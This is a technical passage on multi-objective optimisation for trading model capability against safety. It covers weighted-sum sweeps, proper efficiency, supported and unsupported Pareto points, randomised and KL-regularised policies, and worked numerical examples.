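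Kuhn and Tucker introduced an earlier notion of proper efficiency in 1950. It excludes solutions where a first-order gain comes with only a second-order loss, as at (1, 0), where gaining ε in one objective loses about ε²/2 in the other. Geoffrion shows that some anomalous solutions still satisfy it. Suppose c = x² and s = −x³, with x at least 0. Moving away from x = 0 gains x² of capability and loses x³ of safety, so the gain per unit lost is 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0. The point x = 0 still satisfies Kuhn and Tucker's definition because the gain is not first-order.

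Positive weights select only properly efficient models. For two objectives the proof is short. Suppose θ\* maximises the weighted sum at w, and an alternative gains Δs of safety while losing Δc of capability. The alternative's sum can't be higher, so (1 − w)·Δs ≤ w·Δc, and therefore

Δs/Δc ≤ w/(1 − w).

In the other direction, the gain in capability per unit of safety lost is at most (1 − w)/w. M is the larger of these two limits. The argument doesn't need convexity. For example, if a training run at w = 0.8 really has maximised the sum, no allowed model gains more than four units of safety per unit of capability lost.

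Geoffrion also proves the converse, that every properly efficient model maximises the sum for some positive weights, when the feasible set is convex and the objectives are concave. For two objectives, this follows from the theorem already proved. Let θ\* be properly efficient with limit M, and take s and s + M·c as new objectives. No allowed model beats θ\* on both. Such a model would have higher safety, so if its capability were no lower, it would dominate θ\*, and if its capability were lower, it would gain more than M units of safety per unit of capability lost.

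The new objectives are also concave, so θ\* maximises a weighted sum of them with non-negative weights. Since both contain s, that sum has the form s + a·c for some a ≥ 0. The same argument with c and c + M·s shows that θ\* maximises c + b·s for some b ≥ 0. It therefore maximises the total,

(1 + a)·c + (1 + b)·s,

in which both weights are positive.

The exchange rate along a front made of finitely many straight pieces takes only finitely many values, so the front has no ends like those of the quarter disc. *Proper Efficiency and the Linear Vector Maximum Problem* shows that every efficient solution is properly efficient when the objectives and constraints are linear. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions. If policies may choose actions at random, the attainable set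 is a convex polytope (a polygon for two objectives), and positive weights can select every Pareto-optimal policy.

### How close positive weights can come

Requiring proper efficiency removes very little from a convex front. Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell proved in 1953 that if the attainable set is non-empty, convex and compact, the points selected by positive weights are dense in the set of Pareto-optimal points. This means that every Pareto-optimal point is either one of the selected points or the limit of a sequence of them. In the plane, a compact set includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity. *Maximal Points of Convex Sets in Locally Convex Topological Vector Spaces* (Woo and Goodrich, 2003) states the theorem in this form.

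For two objectives, the proof uses only the converse theorem and the earlier result that raising w never raises safety. Let P be a Pareto-optimal pair selected only at w = 1. By compactness, a pair is selected at each w below 1, and some sequence of these pairs approaches an attainable pair L as w rises to 1. Since the weight on safety falls to zero, L has the highest attainable capability, which is also P's capability. Every pair selected at a weight below 1 is at least as safe as P, so L is too. If L were safer, it would dominate P, so L must equal P. The same argument works at w = 0 with the objectives exchanged.

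A developer who sweeps only positive weights can therefore come as close as desired to an end of the front such as (1, 0). Positive weights also avoid the ties that a zero weight can create. The theorem doesn't determine how close to 1 the weight must be. On the quarter disc, w = 0.99 gives a point about 0.01 from the end. If the front is c = 1 − s⁴ instead, the maximiser satisfies 4w·s³ = 1 − w, and w = 0.99 still gives a safety score of about 0.14.

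Peleg (1972), in *Topological properties of the efficient point set*, gives another proof of the density theorem and uses it to show that the efficient points of a closed convex set form a contractible set, one that can shrink continuously to a single point within itself. Such a set is in one piece, so if the attainable set is closed and convex, a gap in a plotted sweep can't be a gap in the front.

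### When a weight selects only one model

By the converse theorem, each Pareto-optimal model is among the maximisers for some weight, but an optimiser may not return that model because others may tie with it. Qiu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose rewards are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Choosing between them at random can give expected rewards anywhere on the line segment between these pairs. Every point on the segment is Pareto optimal and maximises the sum at w = 0.5, so that weight doesn't determine which one training returns.

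Strict concavity rules out such ties. An objective is strictly concave if a blend of two different settings always scores higher than the corresponding average of their scores. Suppose both objectives are strictly concave, the feasible set is convex, and two different settings maximise the weighted sum. Their midpoint would then be feasible and have a higher weighted sum, which is a contradiction, so each weight selects at most one setting. For weights strictly between 0 and 1, only one objective needs to be strictly concave, as long as the other is concave.

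If both objectives are strictly concave, giving one of them zero weight still gives a Pareto optimal model, because no two models can tie for the highest score on the other. For strictly convex losses, Grasmair concludes that a model is Pareto optimal exactly when it minimises the weighted sum for some non-negative weights.

The losses x² and (1 − x)² are strictly convex, and each weight w selects a different model, x = 1 − w. But several weights may select the same model, even when the objectives are strictly concave. For example, if c = −(2 − x)² and s = −(1 + x)², with x between 0 and 1, the maximiser is x = 3w − 1 for weights between 1/3 and 2/3. All lower weights select x = 0 and all higher weights select x = 1, so about two-thirds of the runs in a sweep with evenly spaced weights would produce one of these two models.

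If the objectives are continuous and the feasible set is compact, strict concavity also makes the selected model change continuously with w, unlike in the three-model list. As w approaches some value, any limit of the selected models must maximise the weighted sum at that value, and there is only one maximiser.

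## What is missed when the front bends inward or runs straight

Suppose model 2 in the three-model example scores (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0.7, 0.6), while models 1 and 3 keep their scores of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9). Model 2 is still Pareto optimal, because model 1 is less safe and model 3 is less capable. But its weighted sum is 0.5 at every weight. Models 1 and 3 have sums of 0.2 + 0.7w and 0.9 − 0.7w. Both equal 0.55 at w = 0.5, and at any other weight the larger of the two is higher than that, so model 2's sum is always at least 0.05 below the highest.

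A sweep therefore returns model 3 at every weight below 0.5 and model 1 at every weight above it. Capability jumps from 0.2 to 0.9, and a finer grid of weights doesn't find a model in between. A developer who needs at least 0.4 on both objectives can accept only model 2, which the sweep doesn't return at any weight.

### Why an inward bend hides models

The midpoint of the straight segment between models 1 and 3 is (0.55, 0.55), which is better than model 2 on both objectives. No model has those scores, but their weighted sum is the average of the sums for models 1 and 3. Whatever the weight, at least one of those two models therefore has a sum as high as the midpoint's, which is higher than model 2's. The same argument applies to every point on the segment, so no weight selects a Pareto-optimal point if a point on the segment between two attainable pairs of scores beats it on both objectives.

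Conversely, if no pair in the convex hull of the enlarged set (the smallest convex set that contains it) beats a Pareto-optimal point on both objectives, then some weight selects that point. The proof is the separating-line proof from the previous section, with the hull in place of the enlarged set.

*A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gives a geometrical argument for why weighted sums produce points from all parts of the trade-off curve only when the curve is convex. The paper minimises its objectives, so its convex curve corresponds to a front that bulges outward here. The "only" applies to an unbroken curve, not to a finite list such as the original three-model example.

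At a point in the middle of a smooth front, only one weight gives a sliding line with the same slope as the front. A line with any other slope crosses the front there, leaving attainable points beyond it. If the front bulges outward, the neighbouring points lie below the matching line, so the point has a higher sum than its neighbours. If the front bends inward, the neighbours on both sides lie beyond the line, so the only weight that could have selected the point gives it a lower sum than its neighbours on the front.

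A sweep can miss much more than the part that bends inward. Take the front

s = 1 − c − 2·((c − 0.5)² − 0.09)²,

with c between 0.1 and 0.9. Safety falls steadily as capability rises, so every point is Pareto optimal. The last term is zero at c = 0.2 and c = 0.8, so (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) lie on the line c + s = 1, and the rest of the front lies below it. The front bends inward only between about c = 0.33 and c = 0.67. But a sweep jumps from c = 0.2 to c = 0.8 at w = 0.5, which skips three-quarters of the capability range. On either side of the bend, the matching line clears the nearby points but cuts through the front further away.

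This bend is very shallow. At c = 0.5, safety is 0.484, which is 0.016 below the straight line, and the weighted sum at w = 0.5 is 0.008 below its maximum. If training at that weight stops with the sum 0.01 below the maximum, it could return any model in the skipped range. A sweep can therefore include a model from the middle of an inward bend, but only because training was incomplete.

In *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019), Lin, Zhen and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a synthetic front that bends inward. A hundred runs with random weights failed to cover the front. Ten runs of their own method, which confines each run to a different region of the plot, produced solutions spread along it.

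### Supported and unsupported points

In the changed example, models 1 and 3 are supported, while model 2 is unsupported, meaning that no weight selects it. Definitions of "supported" differ in more than whether they allow zero weights. Könen and Stiglmayr found four in the literature. Converted to scores, a Pareto-optimal point counts as supported if it

1. lies on the boundary of the convex hull of the attainable set,
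2. lies on the boundary of the convex hull of the enlarged set,
3. remains undominated when all blends of Pareto-optimal points count as attainable, or
4. maximises a weighted sum with positive weights.

All four definitions agree when the objectives and constraints are linear, but they can disagree otherwise. The ends of the quarter disc in the previous section satisfy the third definition but not the fourth, because the weighted sum selects them only when one weight is zero.

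The first and second definitions disagree about model 2 in the changed three-model example. The convex hull of three points that don't lie on a line is a triangle with all three corners on its boundary, so model 2 is supported under the first definition. It isn't supported under the second, because the enlarged set's hull extends past it to the segment between models 1 and 3. This example contradicts Könen and Stiglmayr's statement that the two definitions always agree. Only the second definition matches selection by non-negative weights.

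With three objectives, allowing zero weights can make even more difference. Könen and Stiglmayr give an example with four solutions whose losses are (2, 9, 1), (3, 6, 1), (8, 3, 1) and (6, 5, 1). The fourth is Pareto optimal, but it never minimizes a weighted sum with all weights positive, because the segment between the second and third passes through (6, 4.2, 1), which dominates the fourth. If all the weight goes on the third loss, the four solutions tie, so the fourth counts as supported under any definition that allows zero weights.

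The same trick works for any problem, because every Pareto-optimal point becomes a maximiser if we add an objective on which all models score the same and give it all the weight. This doesn't show whether a useful sweep would find those points. With two objectives and a finite list of models, allowing zero weights makes no difference, because a Pareto-optimal point that maximises the weighted sum when one weight is zero also does so when that weight is positive but small enough.

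In combinatorial problems, such as choosing which items to pack, unsupported points typically outnumber supported ones. Könen and Stiglmayr argue that users shouldn't neglect the unsupported points, since they may be reasonable compromises. But they also cite a 2024 computational study by Sayın that found the supported points represented the whole front well in packing and assignment problems. Missing many points is therefore less serious if they lie close to supported ones. In the changed three-model example, the only missed model is far from both of the others.

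### Two discrete environments

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested weighted sums on Deep Sea Treasure, a problem with a known front of ten points that bends inward. An agent steers a submarine towards one of several treasures. Treasures farther away are worth more, but the agent loses a point for each step, so the two objectives are treasure and speed.

They used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state. Their first version keeps a separate estimate for each objective and chooses actions by the weighted sum. The second uses Chebyshev scalarization, which multiplies each objective's shortfall from an ideal value by its weight and chooses the action whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. They trained both with eleven weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A third method, Pareto Q-learning, learns many trade-offs in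 one run without weights. All results are averages over ten random seeds.

The table also gives the hypervolume, which is the area that the points dominate above a fixed reference point.

| Method | Points found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| Full front | 10 | 801.84 |

As the theory predicts, the weighted sum found only the two ends of the front, (1, −1) and (18.61, −8.64), where the first number is treasure and the second is the penalty for steps, both discounted for delay. The point (13.71, −8.33), for example, is also on the front, but it lies below the segment joining the ends, which passes through (13.71, −6.51). The two ends score equally when treasure has a weight of about 0.30, so perfect training would return the nearest treasure at four of the eleven weights and the farthest at the other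 seven.

The two ends alone account for 97% of the full hypervolume. A developer who judged the sweep by hypervolume could easily overlook the eight missing points.

Chebyshev scalarization found just one more point than the weighted sum. It can select points where the front bends inward, so an inward bend doesn't explain the points it still missed. Shah and Jeewa note that Q-learning isn't guaranteed to converge to a Pareto-optimal solution when it uses Chebyshev scalarization to choose actions.

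Both scalarized methods also found solutions during training that they later lost. Shah and Jeewa suspect that scalarization favors certain regions of the front. A simpler explanation for the weighted sum in Deep Sea Treasure is that every point between the ends of the front has a lower weighted sum than one of the ends, so successful training moves away from it. A developer who saves models during training may therefore find useful compromises among them that are missing from the final results.

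The second environment, Four-Room, gave the opposite ranking. The agent collects red circles, green triangles and blue squares on its way to a goal, and each type of item is a separate objective. With 64 combinations of weights, the weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.38, compared with 49 for Chebyshev scalarization. The results table lists 12 solutions for the weighted sum and 9 for Chebyshev scalarization, while the text gives 14 and 11. Pareto Q-learning couldn't handle the larger number of states.

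Nobody knows the true front in Four-Room, so the experiment can't show how many points either method missed. Shah and Jeewa suggest that the weighted sum did better because not all of the front bends inward. This is plausible, but the two methods also differ in how well they train, and the hypervolumes don't separate the effect of training from the effect of the front's shape.

### Ties on a straight stretch

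If model 2 scores (0.5, 0.6), it lies on the segment between models 1 and 3. All three then have a weighted sum of 0.55 at w = 0.5, so model 2 is supported. But a sweep may still miss it, because no weight gives it a higher sum than both of the others. Model 3 has the highest sum when w is below 0.5, model 1 has the highest when w is above 0.5, and at 0.5 the optimiser may return any of the three.

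Straight stretches of a continuous front, as in the earlier example of choosing between two actions at random, behave in the same way. At one weight, all the points on a stretch have the same weighted sum, and the starting parameters and random noise determine which one training returns. At every other weight, one of the ends scores better than the rest of the stretch. Changing the weight from 0.499 to 0.501 can move the result from one end to the other, and no weight reliably selects a particular point between the ends.

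### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent moves among three states, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must move to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability solves the problem, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each state.

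A weighted sum replaces the two requirements with rewards. The agent earns 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2.

| Weights | Best behaviour |
|---|---|
| λ₁ and λ₂ both below 1 | Return to R0 whenever possible, spending half the time there |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R1 |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R2 |
| λ₁ and λ₂ both equal to 1 | Every policy ties |

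The first policy leaves only half the time for R1 and R2 together, while the task requires two-thirds. The next two each stay in a single region. In the remaining cases, such as λ₁ = λ₂ = 2, or λ₁ = 1 with λ₂ below 1, some other policy also earns more than the required one.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues write that no linear combination of rewards can induce the required policy. The policy does maximise the weighted sum at λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, but so does every other policy, including those that never visit R1. At all other weights it is not a maximiser. The required policy is therefore supported, but no fixed weighting makes a learner settle on it. This is a three-objective version of a straight stretch of the front. The fractions of time in the three states always add up to 1, so the attainable set is a flat piece of a plane, and equal weights give every point on it the same sum.

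They expect such ties to be widespread. A reinforcement learning problem with a single reward always has a best policy that takes a fixed action in each state. Problems with several requirements often need a policy that chooses actions at random. If such a policy maximises a weighted sum, at least one fixed-action policy must tie with it, so a learner can maximise the sum without finding the policy the task requires.

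Adjusting the weights during training doesn't remove the problem. A standard approach raises a region's weight when the agent spends too little time there and lowers it when the agent spends too much. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tried this, the policy for R1 kept switching between always leaving and always staying. The average over the whole run met the requirement of one third, but the policy at any single moment did not. They instead keep updating the weights while the trained agent acts, so that it alternates in the right proportions between policies that would each fail alone. In a larger version with four regions, all 100 test runs met the requirements.

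### Finding the cause of a jump

When a sweep produces two groups of models with nothing between them, the front may bend inward or run straight, the weights may be too far apart, or training may have failed. These causes look the same in the plot, but further runs can distinguish them. Let A and B be the models on either side of the gap, with A trained at the lower weight and B at the higher.

Failed optimisation is the cause to check first, because the other tests assume that training maximised each sum. The developer can compute every trained model's weighted sum at every weight in the sweep without new training. If another model has a higher sum at some weight than the model trained at that weight, that run failed. Restarting each run from the parameters of the model trained at a neighbouring weight, or with other seeds and learning rates, can expose more failures. Even if no restart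 finds a higher sum, the original run may still have failed, because all of the restarts may have missed the same better model.

A model may respond slowly to a changed weight. In one experiment on the monitoring problem, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues updated the policy by small gradient steps while the weights changed. The weight on R1 rose above 1 after about 382,000 rollouts (short runs of the agent), but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. Stopping between those points would have given a policy that suited the old weight.

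**A coarse grid.** If B has Δc more capability than A and Δs less safety, the two tie at

w = Δs/(Δc + Δs).

The developer should train once more at this weight. If the new model has a higher sum than A and B, it lies beyond the segment between them, and the original grid was too coarse. For example, if model 2 is at (0.5, 0.61), its sum at w = 0.5 is 0.555, while models 1 and 3 still tie at 0.55. Model 2 has the highest sum only between about w = 0.492 and w = 0.506, so a sweep at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on would miss it.

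If no allowed model has a higher sum than A and B at the weight where they tie, adding more weights between the ones that produced A and B won't help. A has the highest sum at its own weight and at the tied weight. Each model's sum changes linearly with w, so A also has the highest sum at every weight between those two. Likewise, B has the highest sum at every weight between the tied weight and its own. Training could return another model only if that model ties with A or B.

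To tell whether the front between A and B is straight or bends inward, the developer can maximise safety while requiring some minimum capability between A's and B's. If the result lies on the segment between A and B, the front touches the segment there. Results on the segment at several capability levels indicate a straight stretch. If the result lies between A and B in capability but below the segment, the front bends inward. If the result is B, no Pareto-optimal model has a capability between the required level and B's.

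Testing a single required capability level may not be enough. If model 2 is at (0.5, 0.5), requiring a capability of 0.55 returns model 1, while requiring 0.4 returns model 2, which is 0.1 below the segment. Kim and de Weck (2005) built a similar test into an adaptive weighted-sum method that changes the weights to focus on unexplored regions and adds inequality constraints there. This lets the method find Pareto-optimal points where the front bends inward.

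A simpler check is to repeat the run at the tied weight with different seeds. If the results spread along the segment with equal weighted sums, the front is probably straight there. If they land only on A and B, the check is inconclusive, because training can produce only the endpoints even when the front between them is straight.

Noise limits how shallow a bend these tests can detect. In the curve described earlier, safety at the middle of the bend is 0.016 below the straight line. If safety is the share of safe answers and is close to one half, its standard error is about 0.016 with 1,000 independent test prompts and 0.005 with 10,000. So 1,000 prompts wouldn't be enough to reliably distinguish this bend from a straight stretch, even though the bend would make exact maximisation skip three-quarters of the capability range.

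## Randomised policies and KL-regularised training

In the changed three-model example, no weight selects model 2 at (0.5, 0.5), and no model reaches (0.55, 0.55), the midpoint between model 1 at (0.9, 0.2) and model 3 at (0.2, 0.9). But the developer could reach the midpoint in expectation by flipping a fair coin to decide whether model 1 or model 3 answers each request. Expected capability would be the average of 0.9 and 0.2, which is 0.55, and expected safety would also be 0.55. Model 2 would then no longer be Pareto optimal, because the randomised policy is better on both objectives.

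The same arithmetic works for any two policies. If policy A has expected scores (c_A, s_A), policy B has (c_B, s_B), and the developer uses A with probability p, the expected scores are

(p·c_A + (1 − p)·c_B, p·s_A + (1 − p)·s_B).

As p goes from 0 to 1, this pair moves along the whole segment between A and B. If the developer may use every such mixture, the attainable set is convex, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the weighted sum for some weight. The argument doesn't require concave objectives, but c and s must be expected values and the developer must be willing to leave part of the decision to chance.

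### Decisions in sequence

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an agent may take hundreds of actions. Such problems are usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. With two objectives, each step gives two rewards.

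Choosing between two policies with one coin flip before the first step averages their scores, but averaging their action probabilities at every step need not. Suppose an assistant first decides whether to refuse or continue, and if it continues, it writes either full instructions or a summary. The (capability, safety) scores are (0, 1) for a refusal, (1, 0) for full instructions and (0.2, 0.2) for a summary. Policy A always continues and writes full instructions. Policy B always refuses, but would write a summary if it reached the second step. One coin flip between A and B gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5). Averaging their probabilities at each step produces a refusal half the time, and full instructions and a summary a quarter of the time each, so the average scores are (0.3, 0.55).

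The quantity to average is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state. For state x and action a, it is

μ(x, a) = Σ_t γᵗ·P(x_t = x and a_t = a),

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derives the properties that make this measure useful. The expected return on an objective is the sum of μ(x, a)·r(x, a) over all states and actions, where r is the expected reward for one step, so the return is linear in μ. The possible measures are exactly the non-negative solutions of one linear equation for each state x′:

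Σ_a μ(x′, a) = p₀(x′) + γ·Σ_{x,a} P(x′|x, a)·μ(x, a).

The left side is the discounted time the agent spends in x′. On the right, p₀(x′) is the probability of starting there, and the sum counts arrivals from all states, including x′. With finitely many states and actions, the solutions form a polytope whose corners correspond to policies that take one fixed action in each state.

The average of two measures satisfies the same equations, so some policy has that average, μ, as its own measure. In each visited state x, that policy takes action a with probability μ(x, a) divided by the sum of μ(x, b) over all actions b. In the assistant example, without discounting, the average of A and B has half a visit each to refusing, going on and writing full instructions, and none to writing a summary. This formula gives a policy that goes on half the time and then always writes full instructions. It scores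 (0.5, 0.5) without storing the result of an earlier coin flip.

The attainable set is convex because the returns are linear in μ and the possible measures form a convex set. Checking whether the expected return is concave in the policy's probabilities would not have revealed this. The expected return contains products of probabilities from different steps, and Grand-Clément shows with a two-step example that it need not be concave in them.

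This use of occupancy measures assumes that both objectives share the same transition probabilities. The probabilities might differ if capability is averaged over ordinary users and safety over attackers, because the two groups reply differently to the same text. According to Grand-Clément, non-negative weights can still select every Pareto-optimal policy in that case, but a policy may need to use the whole history. Maximising the weighted sum also becomes NP-hard, even with two objectives and equal weights, so no known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently.

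### Mixing the results of a sweep

A developer who can randomise doesn't need to train a separate model for every point on the front. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines a convex coverage set as a collection of policies that includes, for every weight, at least one that maximises the weighted sum. With finitely many states and actions, the collection needs only policies that take one fixed action in each state, because the weighted sum is a single reward and some policy of this kind always maximises it. The survey cites a 2009 result by Vamplew and colleagues that mixtures of the policies in this collection reach every point of the Pareto front.

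For two objectives, mixing neighbouring policies in the collection gives every point on the segments between them. A policy that scored beyond those segments would have a higher weighted sum than every policy in the collection at some weight. This is impossible because the collection contains a maximiser for that weight.

In the original three-model example, where model 2 scores (0.7, 0.6), the collection is models 1, 2 and 3. A developer who needs an expected safety of 0.75 can send half the requests to model 2 and half to model 3, for expected scores of (0.45, 0.75). Roijers and colleagues point out that developers should mix only neighbours this way. For example, an equal mixture of models 1 and 3 scores (0.55, 0.55), which model 2 dominates.

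Mixing also gives control over a straight stretch of the front, where no weight reliably selects a particular point. A developer who has the policies at both ends can select one by choosing the mixing probability.

### Policies that must be deterministic

Roijers and colleagues adapt an example that White published in 1982. An agent has one state and three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). It chooses an action at every step, indefinitely. If it must take the same action every time, there are three policies, and all are Pareto optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9, their total returns are (30, 0), (0, 30) and (10, 10). The third policy has a weighted sum of 10 at every weight, while the better of the other two always has at least 15, so no weight selects the third. If the agent may choose at random, an equal mixture of the first two actions has an expected return of (15,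 15), which dominates the third policy.

The agent can do nearly as well without randomising by alternating between the first two actions, which gives a return of about (15.8, 14.2). Alternating beats repeating the third action on both objectives whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. A policy that keeps track of time can therefore replace randomisation in a long task, but not in a decision that occurs only once.

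Some uses rule out randomisation. Roijers and colleagues suggest that flipping a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate, and Grand-Clément notes that a random policy leaves part of the decision to a number generator, which may be hard to explain to practitioners. Qiu and colleagues show that when policies must be deterministic, the maximisers of the weighted sum may be only some of the Pareto-optimal policies. The others are unsupported points, which no sweep of the weights finds, as in the previous section.

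### The best policy under a KL penalty

Language models usually sample their answers, and the KL penalty gives the best sampling policy a simple formula. Take a single prompt and write the weighted reward of answer y as

r_w(y) = w·r_c(y) + (1 − w)·r_s(y).

Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ_y π(y)·r_w(y) − β·Σ_y π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Define a policy π\* by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential factor and then dividing by a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

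π\*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r_w(y)/β)/Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r_w(y) = β·log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

Substituting this for r_w(y) in J cancels the reference probabilities, and what remains is

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique maximiser. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026), a paper on spacing the weights in a sweep, gives the same formula for problems with one state.

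The formula is easiest to read as odds. For two answers y₁ and y₂,

π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)]·exp((r_w(y₁) − r_w(y₂))/β).

At β = 0.2, an advantage of 0.1 in weighted reward multiplies the reference odds by about 1.65. Answers with zero probability under the reference model stay at zero whatever their reward, and all other answers keep a nonzero probability. The formula applies to each prompt separately, provided that the network can represent the resulting policy.

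### Three possible answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. A full answer has rewards (1, 0), a refusal (0, 1) and a partial answer (0.4, 0.4). Let β be 0.2.

At w = 0.5, the weighted rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing by 0.2 and taking exponentials gives 12.18, 12.18 and 7.39, which add up to 31.75. The probabilities are about 0.384, 0.384 and 0.233. Expected capability is 0.384 + 0.4 × 0.233, or about 0.477, and expected safety is the same. The other rows below are calculated the same way.

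| w | Full answer | Refusal | Partial answer | Expected capability | Expected safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.088 | 0.889 |
| 0.4 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.297 | 0.661 |
| 0.5 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.233 | 0.477 | 0.477 |
| 0.6 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.661 | 0.297 |
| 0.8 | 0.844 | 0.042 | 0.114 | 0.889 | 0.088 |

The expected scores change smoothly with the weight, but the balanced scores at w = 0.5 come mostly from averaging over full answers and refusals, which together make up about 77% of the model's responses. The partial answer is not the most likely response at any of these weights, and it appears as often as it does mainly because the reference model gives it a probability of one third.

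Lowering β weakens the pull of the reference model. At w = 0.5, the probability of the partial answer is 1/(1 + 2·exp(0.1/β)).

| β | Full answer | Refusal | Partial answer | Each expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.344 | 0.344 | 0.311 | 0.469 |
| 0.2 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.233 | 0.477 |
| 0.1 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.484 |
| 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.494 |
| 0.02 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.003 | 0.500 |

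As β approaches zero, the policy approaches a fair coin flip between a full answer and a refusal. The coin flip has expected scores of (0.5, 0.5), while a partial answer scores only (0.4, 0.4). The policy would instead approach always giving the partial answer if that answer scored above 0.5 on each objective. The same would happen with the current scores if the developer multiplied the rewards, because the product is 0.16 for the partial answer and zero for a full answer or a refusal.

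At w = 0.5, the limiting policy gives the full answer and the refusal equally often only because the reference model assigns them equal probability. If those probabilities were 0.6 and 0.1, the limiting policy would give the full answer six times out of seven. When two answers tie on the weighted reward, their relative frequency depends on their probabilities under the reference model.

A small β also makes the result very sensitive to the weight. With the uniform reference, the odds of a full answer against a refusal are exp((2w − 1)/β). At β = 0.2, these odds stay between 1 to 9 and 9 to 1 for weights from about 0.28 to 0.72. At β = 0.02, that range shrinks to about 0.478 to 0.522, and a sweep in steps of 0.1 would include only one weight within it, 0.5. Without a penalty, the policy jumps at w = 0.5 from always refusing to always answering in full.

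### The front that a sweep traces

Because the two weights add up to 1, the developer can move the KL penalty inside each objective:

J(π) = w·(c − β·KL) + (1 − w)·(s − β·KL).

Here c and s are the expected rewards, and KL is the divergence of π from the reference policy. A sweep at fixed β is a weighted-sum sweep over two regularised objectives, c − β·KL and s − β·KL. For a single prompt, both objectives are strictly concave in the answer probabilities. Each weight therefore has exactly one optimal policy, which changes continuously with the weight, and the sweep reaches every point on the Pareto front of the regularised objectives.

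For sequential problems, Jiang and colleagues reach the same conclusion through occupancy measures. The losses they minimise are the negated regularised returns, which are strongly convex in the occupancy measure, although generally not convex in the policy. The argument also requires every state's occupancy to be above some positive minimum, so that each measure corresponds to exactly one policy.

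The front of the expected rewards is a different curve, which in the three-answer example is the straight segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). At w = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the two ways of scoring rank the trained policy and the coin flip in opposite orders.

| Policy | Expected rewards | KL from reference | Regularised scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularised optimum | (0.477, 0.477) | 0.024 | (0.472, 0.472) |
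| Coin flip between full answer and refusal | (0.500, 0.500) | 0.405 | (0.419, 0.419) |
| Always a partial answer | (0.400, 0.400) | 1.099 | (0.180, 0.180) |

Although the coin flip dominates the trained policy on expected rewards, the trained policy dominates on regularised scores. Neither result means that training failed. The trained policy is Pareto optimal if staying close to the reference counts as a third objective, so no policy at the same distance or closer is better on one reward and at least as good on the other. A plot of c against s omits this distance, which varies along the sweep. It is 0.024 at w = 0.5 and about 0.87 at w = 1.

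The KL penalty can hold the optimal policy below the reward front, but its weighted reward falls short of the maximum by at most β·log(1/q), where q is the reference probability of the best answer. This is because a policy that always gives the best answer incurs a penalty of β·log(1/q), and the optimum has at least as high a value of J. The bound shrinks to zero with β, but it can be large for long answers, which may have tiny reference probabilities. If q is one in a million and β is 0.2, the bound is about 2.8, which is uninformative when rewards run from 0 to 1.

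Expected capability can fall when its weight w rises, even if training finds the exact optimum. Suppose there are only two answers, with (capability, safety) rewards of (0.5, 1) and (0.4, 0), equal reference probabilities and β = 0.2. The first answer is better on both objectives, but mostly on safety. When all the weight is on safety (w = 0), its weighted advantage is 1 and the policy chooses it 99.3% of the time. When all the weight is on capability (w = 1), the advantage is 0.1 and the share falls to 62.2%. Expected capability therefore falls from 0.499 to 0.462.

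The earlier proof that raising w never lowers capability now applies to the regularised objectives, so this result doesn't contradict it. The regularised capability score rises from about 0.369 to 0.456 because the policy moves much closer to the reference. The penalty cancels when one regularised score is subtracted from the other, so c − s can never fall as w rises. If c − s falls in a sweep at fixed β, the cause is training error or noise, but c alone can fall without either.

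Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using β = 0.05 and two reward models, one for the summary's quality and one for its factual faithfulness. For evenly spaced weights, the resulting models had a hypervolume of 3.76 when the score included the KL penalty and 4.00 when it used rewards alone, each with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Including the penalty therefore made little difference to the scores. But both scores come from the same trained models, so the comparison can't show how much reward they would have gained from training with a smaller penalty.

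### Where averaging fails

A developer may train a randomised policy and then serve only its most likely answer to each prompt. In the three-answer example, this removes the smooth trade-off, because the served answer is a refusal at every weight below 0.5 and a full answer at every weight above it.

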